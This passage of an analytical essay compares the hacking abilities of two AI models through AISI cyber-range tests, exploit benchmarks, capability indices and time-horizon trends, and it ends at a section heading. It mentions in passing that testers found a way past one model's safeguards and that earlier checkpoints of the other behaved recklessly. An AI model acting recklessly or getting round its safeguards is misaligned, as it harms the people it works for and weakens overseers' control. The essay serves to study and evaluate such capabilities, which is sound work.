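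Limited access probably made the danger more credible, because a company that turns away customers gives up revenue. It was also unusual. Zvi noted in *Claude Mythos* that no model since OpenAI's GPT-2 had been off limits to the public at first. The White House then urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access, on national security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios.

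Restricting access does not seem to be enough to draw attention on its own, though. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, and even Willison, who follows the field closely, struggled with the announcement. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a variant of a model already on sale, and OpenAI did not present it as a leap. Mythos Preview stood out because Anthropic withheld the whole model and gave an alarming reason for doing so.

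Late independent testing delayed news of GPT-5.5's hacking ability because OpenAI had not made a strong claim of its own. Axios and Schneier both relied on AISI's comparison, which came a week after GPT-5.5's launch. AISI's test of Mythos Preview also came about a week after launch, but by then Anthropic's claims had already made headlines.

The idea that other launches drew attention away from GPT-5.5 is more speculative. Between 7 and 23 April, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4-Cyber, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A busy reader could easily take GPT-5.5 for a routine update, particularly because its version number was only 0.1 higher than its predecessor's. Ziegler thought the improvement was larger than one would expect from that number. None of this shows that the other launches caused people to overlook GPT-5.5's hacking ability.

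The absence of a visible disaster is an even weaker explanation. It may have made people less worried by June, but it can't explain what reporters chose to write in the last week of April, when nobody yet knew whether a disaster would follow.

The launch order, the access rules, the framing and the leak all favoured Mythos Preview. With only two launches to compare, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

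### Overhyped or underrated

Sceptics of Mythos Preview have a serious case. Anthropic withheld the model because of the danger it described, but sixteen days later a competitor began selling one that did about as well on AISI's tests. Outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's findings, and older models could apparently have found some of the same flaws. Anthropic's claims at launch also went further than AISI's results. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* summarised those results as showing no reliable autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

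Anthropic also stood to gain from the story, because it was advertising a model that would cost participants five times as much per input token as GPT-5.5 once their credits ran out. But it gave up sales to everyone else, which made the publicity expensive.

The strongest reply comes from tests that did not exist in April. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic launched it. On the newer ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution, the top level, for 21 of 41 flaws. Only one other model reached that level, for two flaws, and it had help from proprietary software built around it. Cheng and Lucas work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models on the benchmark itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

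Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype. It had doubts about vulnerability discovery, where a surge in spending could explain many of the new findings. The charge that the model was overhyped has some merit if it means that Anthropic overestimated its lead over competitors, but the advance in exploit development was real.

The argument that GPT-5.5 was underrated starts from the same AISI comparison. Because the two models were about equal, people should either worry less about Mythos Preview or more about GPT-5.5, but the comparison alone can't settle which. AISI's trend over time is more helpful. The Decoder reports that both models were well above it, so GPT-5.5 was unusual in its own right.

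GPT-5.5 was also much easier to obtain. Any subscriber could use it, while Anthropic had chosen Mythos Preview's users one organisation at a time. For a defender, a slightly weaker model that millions of people can use may matter more than a stronger one limited to vetted companies, especially since AISI had found a way past an early version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Some evidence counts against this reading. CAISI's experts were unimpressed, and Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 clearly behind the released Mythos Preview in exploit development. Even so, "underrated" is easier to defend than "overhyped", because GPT-5.5 did not have to equal Mythos Preview in everything to be underrated. Its hacking ability only had to deserve more notice than a late section of a launch post.

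### What the lack of a catastrophe can show

Epoch AI described a popular argument for calm: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, OpenAI released it, and no cyber catastrophe followed. GPT-5.5 had been available for seven weeks at the time of that review.

How much those weeks prove depends on how likely a visible catastrophe was in the first place. Let p be the probability, before launch, that a model is dangerous, and q the chance that a dangerous model would cause a visible catastrophe within the period. If a harmless model never causes one, then after a quiet period:

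probability that the model is dangerous = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

As an invented example, suppose that p, the probability that a model is dangerous, is 50%. If q, the chance that a dangerous model would cause a catastrophe, is 80%, a quiet period lowers p to about 17%, which is strongly reassuring. If safeguards and patching cut q to 10%, a quiet period lowers p only to about 47%, which is barely reassuring. A quiet period is therefore a good reason for calm only if q is high, and both companies were working to make it low.

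OpenAI used one automated system to pick out GPT-5.5 conversations about security and a second to assess them and block high-risk answers. It could also suspend accounts. OpenAI reported that the final version of these safeguards blocked every verified high-severity bypass from its outside testing campaigns, but AISI could not confirm how well that version worked. For Mythos Preview, the main safeguard was the access list, so the lack of a disaster is even weaker evidence of what the model could have done in public.

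Defenders were also changing the software that attackers target. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more high-severity and critical flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Recording a flaw does not fix it, and a published fix can show attackers where to look before users install it. But attackers could otherwise have found many of these flaws first.

Seven weeks is also a short time to see the results of an attack. Intruders may stay hidden for months, and victims do not always disclose what happened or know whether an AI model helped.

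The quiet period is evidence against any prediction that GPT-5.5's release would quickly overwhelm defenders despite its safeguards. It does not refute Zvi's prediction that chaos would follow if anyone with a credit card could use Mythos Preview, because the model was not available that widely in April.

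## Two versions of Mythos Preview under one name

On 13 May 2026, thirteen days after judging that GPT-5.5 had reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that did better than GPT-5.5 on two ranges. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 and every other model at zero completions in ten.

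Cooling Tower, the industrial range, has only seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, but it has been harder for models to finish than The Last Ones.

The new results came out on the same day as Bruce Schneier's notice, as the old verdict was spreading. AISI's evidence for parity came entirely from the earlier checkpoint.

### Which version AISI tested and which one partners received

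According to Anthropic's system card, published at launch on 7 April, the company saved several checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which it calls snapshots, and gave its own staff the first early version on 24 February. It also gave "an early snapshot" to outside testers, who tried it on cyber ranges and capture-the-flag tasks.

Anthropic doesn't name these testers, but their findings closely match AISI's April results. The model was the first to finish a simulated attack on a corporate network, it failed on an industrial range, and the testers concluded that it could attack small networks with weak security. The only visible difference is in the estimated human working time, which is "over 10 hours" in the system card and 20 hours in AISI's account. AISI has since described its April work as "pre-deployment testing". It almost certainly tested an early checkpoint first.

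The partners in Project Glasswing received a later version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the results in its system card come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted, so the final version existed by 7 April. It also distinguishes earlier snapshots from "the released model" when it explains its biology tests.

It is less certain that the checkpoint AISI tested in May was this final version. AISI said only that it received the checkpoint after publishing its April results, and didn't say when Anthropic had made it. Epoch AI says explicitly that partners received the stronger version on 7 April. It doesn't cite a document for this, but it tested Mythos Preview before release and may have known directly.

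Either of two press reports, however, could reasonably lead a reader to conclude that Anthropic had upgraded its partners' model in May. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities" a month after launch. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that partners had also received the new checkpoint, but gave no date.

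In its 22 May progress report on Glasswing, Anthropic said "Mythos Preview" had finished both ranges. It mentioned no upgrade, although partners had been using the model for six weeks. This fits Epoch AI's account, which is the most likely one, but an undisclosed update after 7 April remains possible.

If Epoch AI is right, the sixteen days between the two launches measure how quickly a rival matched a checkpoint that Glasswing partners never received. For 36 days, until the May results appeared, AISI's April figures also understated the hacking ability of the model that partners did have.

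A delay like this can happen because long tests have to start before a model is finished, and by the time the results are ready, the developer may have a better version. Anthropic gave this reason for running its biology trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot. It then used faster automated tests to check that the snapshot and the released model had comparable biology abilities.

The versions also differed in behaviour. All the severe incidents of reckless behaviour that Anthropic described involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview, which had not yet received some of the most effective training against it. Safety findings, like test scores, can therefore be specific to one checkpoint.

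### Whether the newer checkpoint was really better

Six completions out of ten look much better than three, but the difference could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test shows how easily. Suppose two models are equally capable and finish nine of their 20 attempts between them. The probability that a particular one of them gets at least six of the nine is:

[C(10,6)·C(10,3) + C(10,7)·C(10,2) + C(10,8)·C(10,1) + C(10,9)·C(10,0)] / C(20,9) = 31,060 / 167,960 ≈ 0.185

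Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Either model could have come out ahead, so the two-sided probability is twice as large, about 0.37. The same probability applies to both relevant comparisons, because GPT-5.5 and the earlier checkpoint each finished three attempts.

For Cooling Tower, with three completions against none, the same test gives a p-value of 0.21. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint would have needed nine completions out of ten to reach that level against a model that had three. GPT-5.5 failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%.

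The newer checkpoint did lead on both ranges, though, which is stronger evidence than a lead on one. An exact test that combines the two ranges, comparing attempts only within the same range, gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Three successes are enough to establish that the newer checkpoint can finish Cooling Tower. Its success rate is uncertain, as is whether GPT-5.5 would finish it with more attempts.

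The average number of steps indicates roughly how far the failed attempts got. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 steps with three completions, so its seven failures averaged about 18 steps. GPT-5.5 had about the same average in April with only two completions, so its eight failures averaged slightly more, between 19 and 20 steps.

The newer checkpoint's three additional completions would have raised the average from 22 to about 26 if its failed attempts had got no further than the older checkpoint's. AISI published the actual average as a curve on a chart, and Epoch AI read the values from that curve. AISI gave no average for Cooling Tower, so Epoch AI had to leave the first completions of that range out of its index of hacking ability.

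Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks are better for ranking two strong models. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave each model two hours for each of 898 flaws.

| Result | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, 520 flaws | 107 | 71 |
| V8 JavaScript engine, 185 flaws | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel, 193 flaws | 12 | 22 |
| Total, using the intended flaw | 157 | 120 |
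| Total, using any flaw | 226 | 210 |
| Successes that survived standard protections | 45 | 21 |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exploited 91 of the same flaws. Mythos Preview exploited another 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, while GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos Preview did not. If the models were equally capable, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. The lead was larger under more realistic conditions. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with standard protections turned on, Mythos Preview solved more than twice as many as GPT-5.5.

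Mythos Preview had a broad lead, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues regard success there as an especially important sign of advanced ability.

The conditions were not quite equal either. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview attempts itself. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview received an additional instruction file.

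The judging differed too. Two AI judges, one built on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.6, decided whether GPT-5.5 had used the intended flaw, and human reviewers resolved disagreements. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge wrongly accepted two of 58 attempts, while the GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes. Without this judging step, Mythos Preview's lead shrinks from 37 flaws to 16.

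ExploitBench supports the same ranking more strongly, since no model other than Mythos Preview reached full code execution with the same tools. The difference was smaller in XBOW's tests of finding flaws in web applications. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for each one it missed (roughly 92%), and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5 (roughly 88%). XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

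The April verdict doesn't hold for the released model in exploit development, where it has a clear lead on the larger benchmarks. The two extra sets of range results also suggest a lead, but they would not have been enough to establish one.

### Changes without a new release

AISI concluded from the May results that capability can jump notably without a new model release, because later versions of the same model can also change AISI's estimates. If partners already had the stronger checkpoint in April, the model hadn't changed since its release, but outsiders had learned more about it. In either case, someone who watched only for new product names would have missed the jump.

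Developers can also change a product after launch and keep its name. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI found a way past them. The update changed what customers could get the model to do, but not necessarily what it was capable of. A new name doesn't guarantee an improvement. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven flaws, while its predecessor exploited 15, partly because the newer model often dismissed flaws as impossible to exploit too soon.

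Better tools can raise a model's performance without changing the model itself. Models work on long tasks through a scaffold, the software that runs their commands, returns the results and keeps track of their progress. The only model besides Mythos Preview to reach ExploitBench's top level did so only with a proprietary scaffold.

Anthropic gave its customers an improvement of this kind on 22 May, when it began offering qualifying security teams the tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview. These included software that maps a codebase, runs several copies of the model to search it, and sorts the findings. Anthropic announced this in the middle of a progress report, and a list of model releases would not include it.

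A larger token budget can have a similar effect. AISI has six tasks that it expects to take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, while GPT-5.5 did so for only five. When AISI removed the limit, the same version of GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt, matching Mythos Preview.

More time helps some models more than others. Wang and colleagues extended the time limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six for two Claude models. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 successes. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours and had not clearly levelled off by the end. The longer runs raised the number of flaws exploited by at least one tested model from 190 to 239. An organisation that assessed its risk from the two-hour results would have underestimated what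 an attacker could do with longer runs.

Some developers test unreleased models in public without revealing whose they are. In spring 2024, several models with names like "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, it confirmed that one of these models, which visitors had been using for days, was a version of GPT-4o.

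Such an appearance can reveal that a release is near, but it provides little evidence of hacking ability, because visitors vote on the quality of answers and cannot give the model a simulated network to attack. Even if a security researcher noticed unusual skill in one of these models, they could not reliably identify its developer or check later that the released model was the same.

### What a tracker needs to record

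A tracker here means anyone who collects test results over time to compare models. Besides a model's name and score, a tracker needs the exact version, the test date, the token budget, the tools and the safeguard settings. AISI's two posts on Mythos Preview show how much of this information can be missing even from careful public reports.

| | April post | May post |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "Claude Mythos Preview" | "newer Mythos Preview checkpoint" |
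| Test date | Before launch, no exact date | After the April post, no exact date |
| Token budget on ranges | 100 million | Up to 100 million |
| Tools used on ranges | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safeguard settings | Not stated | Not stated |

The matching token budgets make it unlikely that extra tokens caused the improvement on The Last Ones. The information about the model version is the weakest, because the April post did not mention an early checkpoint. If it had, reporters would have had a reason to ask whether partners were using something stronger. AISI may not have been free to disclose this, since developers often set conditions when they share unreleased models.

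Safeguard settings can affect a result more than anything else in the record. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws on ExploitGym with OpenAI's safety filters off. With the default filters on and ordinary prompts, it exploited none, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. Only the result with the filters on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model without trying to bypass them.

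Besides noting whether the filters were on, a tracker should count refusals separately from failures, because models also learn during training to refuse some requests. GPT-5.4 declined 36 ExploitGym tasks for safety reasons even with the filters off. The tracker should also record which access programme the tester used, since OpenAI offers both GPT-5.5 and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders.

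Epoch AI already follows part of this approach. It lists the early and April versions of Mythos Preview separately, and for AISI's ranges it uses only runs with 100 million tokens. The one exception is an old model that had a lower token limit but stopped improving long before reaching it. But when OpenAI's system cards give several scores for the same model, Epoch AI keeps only the most recent. That is sensible for ranking models, but it removes the evidence that a score has changed, so a tracker meant to detect unannounced changes should keep every result.

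The developer of a closed-weight model assigns its version identifier, and outsiders cannot inspect the weights to check it. The best independent check is to run the same tasks at regular intervals with the same budget and tools. This takes more attempts than AISI's usual ten. If an update raised a model's true success rate from 30% to 60%, evaluators would need about 50 attempts before the update and 50 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

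The tasks also need to leave room for improvement. Mythos Preview already scores 100% on Cybench, so a repeat test could detect a decline in a later version but not an improvement.

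## Turning test scores into months: Epoch's cyber index and AISI's task-length trend

Even complete test results do not show how many months separate two models. A score of 60% on a hard benchmark can reflect more skill than 90% on an easy one, and many models have never been tested on the same benchmarks. Scores also rise unevenly over time. The leading models may gain ten points on a test in one month and none in the next three.

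Evaluators convert test scores into months in two ways. Epoch AI and CAISI combine many benchmarks into an index that gives each model a single number. AISI and the firm Lyptus Research estimate how many hours a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. Both methods then use the past progress of leading models to convert a difference in ability into months.

### Putting different tests on one scale

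The indices use item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams. When students answer different sets of questions, the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. In its version, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

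This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the model's ability matches the task's difficulty.

CAISI reports ability in points, and each additional 200 points triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. On that task, a model 200 points weaker has odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance, and a model 400 points weaker has odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance.

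The same arithmetic can be used to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model solves 50% of an easy benchmark and a newer model solves 75%. If the tasks within each benchmark are equally hard, the newer model is 200 points stronger. On a harder benchmark, the newer model solves 50% and the latest model solves 75%, which adds another 200 points. The latest model should therefore solve about 90% of the easy benchmark, though it was never tested on it.

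A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once by finding the values that best fit the recorded results. CAISI's May calculation covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A model with few results gets a wide margin of error, as Kimi K3 did in July because UK AISI and CAISI had only its ExploitBench results to place it on the scale.

CAISI estimates a lag in months by plotting scores against release dates and finding when the leading models were at the follower's level. In May, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 had 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. CAISI judged that DeepSeek's model performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

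How many months a deficit represents depends on how fast the leading models were improving. If GPT-5 also had about 800 points, the leading models gained roughly 200 points in the six months up to Opus 4.6 in February, then 261 points in the eleven weeks up to GPT-5.5. A 200-point deficit could therefore mean two months or six, depending on where it falls on the scale.

On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed the closed-weight frontier by an average of 8 points, which corresponded to four months. OpenAI had taken about eight months to make a similar gain, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

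### Epoch AI's index and its June ranking

Epoch AI's method differs from CAISI's in one important detail. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked with each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its result on every task. They gave each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and models go from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything over a narrow range of ability. A mix of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler slope, so the benchmark stays useful for longer.

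Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. The best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the gap of about 0.2 units across the top ten models in late 2025 equals a little over four months of progress, which suggests that several developers were close together even before the jumps of April 2026.

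In June, Epoch AI adapted this method to about fifteen hacking benchmarks and called the result the Cyber-ECI. The index can combine benchmarks with different marking rules, as long as each benchmark uses the same rule for every model. For example, AISI averages the results of single attempts, while OpenAI counts a task as solved if one of 16 attempts succeeds. A more generous rule makes a benchmark easier for every model, and the index accounts for this when estimating the benchmark's difficulty.

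Epoch AI compared each model with a straight-line trend in scores since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The estimate for Mythos Preview applies to the version Anthropic's partners received.

"Seven months ahead" means that, at the usual pace, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's score around 7 November 2026 instead of 7 April. They would have reached GPT-5.5's score around 23 July, so the gap between the two models equals about three and a half months of progress at that pace.

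The two intervals overlap, but this does not mean the models were probably equal, because both estimates use the same trend line and an error in the line would move them in the same direction. The interval for Mythos Preview is also lopsided, probably because Epoch AI divides the model's lead in points by the slope of the line. A slightly flatter line adds more months than a slightly steeper one takes away.

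### How saturated tests hid the difference

Many comparisons in the spring showed the models to be about equal, which is surprising if Mythos Preview was so far ahead. AISI's early checkpoint explains part of this. Epoch AI's other explanation is that many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated.

A logistic curve is nearly flat at the top, so a real difference in ability barely changes the score there. For example, a 200-point lead on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, if the weaker model solves 20, the stronger one should solve 30, a clear difference. If the weaker model solves 38, the stronger one should solve only about 39. One additional task could easily be luck, so an evaluator would report that the models perform alike.

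ExploitBench and ExploitGym left more room for higher scores. Even Mythos Preview exploited only about 27% of the ExploitGym flaws that Epoch AI considered exploitable. According to Epoch AI, much of Mythos Preview's rise on the index came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's collection of 405 Ethereum smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

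An index based on logistic curves handles saturation better than a simple average of scores. An average gives a one-point difference on Cybench the same weight as a one-point difference on ExploitGym. A logistic curve predicts nearly the same score for all strong models on a saturated benchmark, so the harder benchmarks largely determine how those models rank.

This works only if the evaluator knows the maximum achievable score. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's flaw descriptions were too vague, so it set the maximum at 95%, but it suspected the true maximum was lower. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. With a maximum of 95%, Mythos Preview's odds of success are about 13% higher than GPT-5.5's. If the maximum were 85%, they would be about 71% higher.

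ExploitGym is much less sensitive to this choice. Mythos Preview's odds are 37% higher if every flaw is exploitable and 42% higher if only 65% are. Epoch AI also found that its results hardly changed for any maximum of 50% or more.

New benchmarks can cause the opposite error. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of recent benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. If the Cyber-ECI inherited this problem, Mythos Preview's success on the newest tests may have raised its score too much. Mythos Preview was ahead on both exploit benchmarks, so there is good evidence that it leads, but the size of its lead in months is less certain.

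A new benchmark may not stay useful for long. Mythos Preview exploited every contract it attempted on SCONE-Bench, so that result is only a lower bound on its ability. In December, both Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run, so their completion rates cannot show which is better.

### One number for several skills

Mythos Preview also didn't lead on some unsaturated tests, so saturation can't explain everything. CAISI tested both models on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, its set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks.

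| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 40.7% ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |

GPT-5.5's lead on CTF-Archive is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Mythos Preview's failure to lead is more important, because its odds of capturing a point on ExploitBench were almost twice GPT-5.5's. If a single ability determined both results and the same advantage carried over, Mythos Preview would have scored roughly 82% on CTF-Archive. It scored 16 points lower, well outside the margin of error.

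CAISI had switched off the developers' outer safeguards, but the models could still refuse puzzles because of their training, which might explain part of the shortfall. The simpler explanation is that Mythos Preview's advantage was largely in exploit development.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. In their data, Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The same problem arises within hacking. Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, and only one of them, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, tests defence. An index built mainly from capture-the-flag tasks could have put GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview or slightly ahead, even if it was calculated correctly.

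### Measuring ability in hours of human work

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

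The 16 minutes measure the task's difficulty by the time a person needs, not the model's speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Evaluators first need to know how long each task takes a person. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Evaluators then run the model on every task and fit a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches the chosen success rate.

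The success rate used to define the horizon can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds at half of four-hour tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at one hour. Its 50% horizon is therefore four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour.

AISI uses the 80% level and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Few models contributed to this trend, but the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one of them.

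### Six long tasks and the newest models

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above AISI's trend, but AISI could not determine by how much. An 80% horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, so estimating it requires the model to fail some long tasks. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and its results would look much the same whether its true horizon were 20 hours or 100.

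A perfect result on six tasks is also weak evidence of 80% reliability. A model that reliably solves 80% of tasks of this length and always fails the rest would solve all of a random set of six about 26% of the time. Running the same six tasks again would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. AISI would need more long tasks, and each one could take an expert a day or more to time. It has only a few human timings even for the current six.

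Without the token limit, AISI says, models succeed too often for it to calculate horizons. But the limit also makes the horizon depend on how many tokens a model needs, so a model that needs many to solve a task looks weaker than one that needs few. For example, GPT-5.5 had an imperfect score on only one of the six long tasks, and that score became perfect when AISI removed the limit.

Lyptus Research studied the token limit more directly. It tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It found that models' time horizon, the length of task they complete with 50% success, had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours with two million tokens. With ten million,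 GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

Horizons from different studies are therefore hard to combine. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study that used five benchmarks and found a horizon of six minutes for the best models, again at a 50% success rate. Going from six minutes to Lyptus Research's three hours takes almost five doublings. If both figures measured the same thing, each doubling would have taken less than two months on average, but Peters found a doubling time of about five months. The difference is more likely due to the studies using different tasks and giving the models different chances to succeed. In the June study, for instance, the models had only one attempt at each task.

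### From a ratio of horizons to a lag

If horizons grow at a steady rate, the ratio between two of them can be converted into time. Let T be the doubling time. After t months, a leading model's horizon has grown by a factor of 2 to the power t/T. Solving for t gives the lag:

lag = T × log₂(leader's horizon / follower's horizon)

Suppose the leader's horizon is four hours and the follower's is one hour, a gap of two doublings. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the follower is 9.4 months behind. This estimate depends heavily on which doubling time the evaluator uses.

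| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Lag for a fourfold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months | about 10 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 16 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 11.4 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 19.6 months |

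AISI's revision between November and February would have cut the estimated lag by more than six months without any change in either model. Unequal token limits can distort the estimate just as much. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon grew 3.4-fold when it received more tokens, which equals about ten months of progress on Lyptus Research's recent trend. If an evaluator gave the leader ten million tokens and an equally capable follower two million, the formula would show a lag of about ten months when there was none.

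Index scores and time horizons should produce similar lags when the data are good. *BRIDGE* (2026) treats a task's difficulty, estimated from models' results, as rising linearly with the logarithm of human working time. A steady gain in index points would then correspond to a steady doubling of the horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their general index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. On their figures, the index's usual yearly gain corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months. But METR's horizons are mainly for software work, and nobody has shown that the same conversion holds for hacking.

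### When matching release dates gives a different answer

In its July study of open-weight models, AISI looked for an earlier closed-weight model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates, rather than using an index or the lag formula. This method doesn't need a doubling time or assume steady progress, but it does need a good match, and which model matches can depend on the test. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on short tasks and almost seven on cyber ranges.

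Evaluators can also match dates using index scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does this with the Cyber-ECI and a later model from the same company.

Comparing the release dates of matching models gives the same lag as the formula when the leading developers improve steadily and release models often, but a different lag after a jump. Suppose the leading model has a horizon of one hour in January, and a new one reaches four hours in April. In May, a rival releases a model with a horizon of one hour. The rival is four months behind by release dates, because its model matches the one from January. The formula compares the rival's model with the April model and gives a lag of 9.4 months.

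A slow period has the opposite effect. If the leaders take a year to raise their horizon from two hours to four, a rival that reaches two hours at the end of that year is twelve months behind by release dates. The formula gives only 4.7 months, because it assumes the leaders doubled their horizon at the usual speed.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are a real example of this disagreement. When GPT-5.5 came out, it was well ahead of the trend on the Cyber-ECI but behind Mythos Preview, which had been released sixteen days earlier. If no older model had reached GPT-5.5's level, matching release dates puts OpenAI at most sixteen days behind. The gap between the two models' scores, however, equaled about three and a half months of normal progress. OpenAI had passed the previous frontier very quickly, but it had not yet matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners were using.

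Neither calculation shows when a rival will reach the newest model's level, which is what defenders usually want to know. That level is fixed once the model is released, so the wait depends on how fast the rival improves. A rival whose horizon doubles every six months needs a year to make up a fourfold difference, however fast the leader improves in the meantime. AISI also warned that the lag it measured in July does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because it matched open-weight models only with models released before those jumps.

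## Software flaws that older and smaller models could already find

Mythos Preview clearly led in exploit development. The evidence on vulnerability discovery is more divided, and some of the progress there seems to have come before April 2026, without a new model to draw attention to it.

AISLE, a security start-up in Prague, had been using AI to search widely used software since mid-2025. Between September 2025 and April 2026, three releases of OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web, disclosed 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, the company found 20 of them using widely available models, including 15 before the April release. Anyone could read about these finds in security advisories, but someone who tracked only model launches and benchmark scores would have missed them.

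Stanislav Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells the system that found the flaws. AISLE profits if customers believe they can do without Mythos Preview. The advisories confirm that the flaws were real, but they don't show how much money or human work it took to find them.

### AISLE's test on selected code

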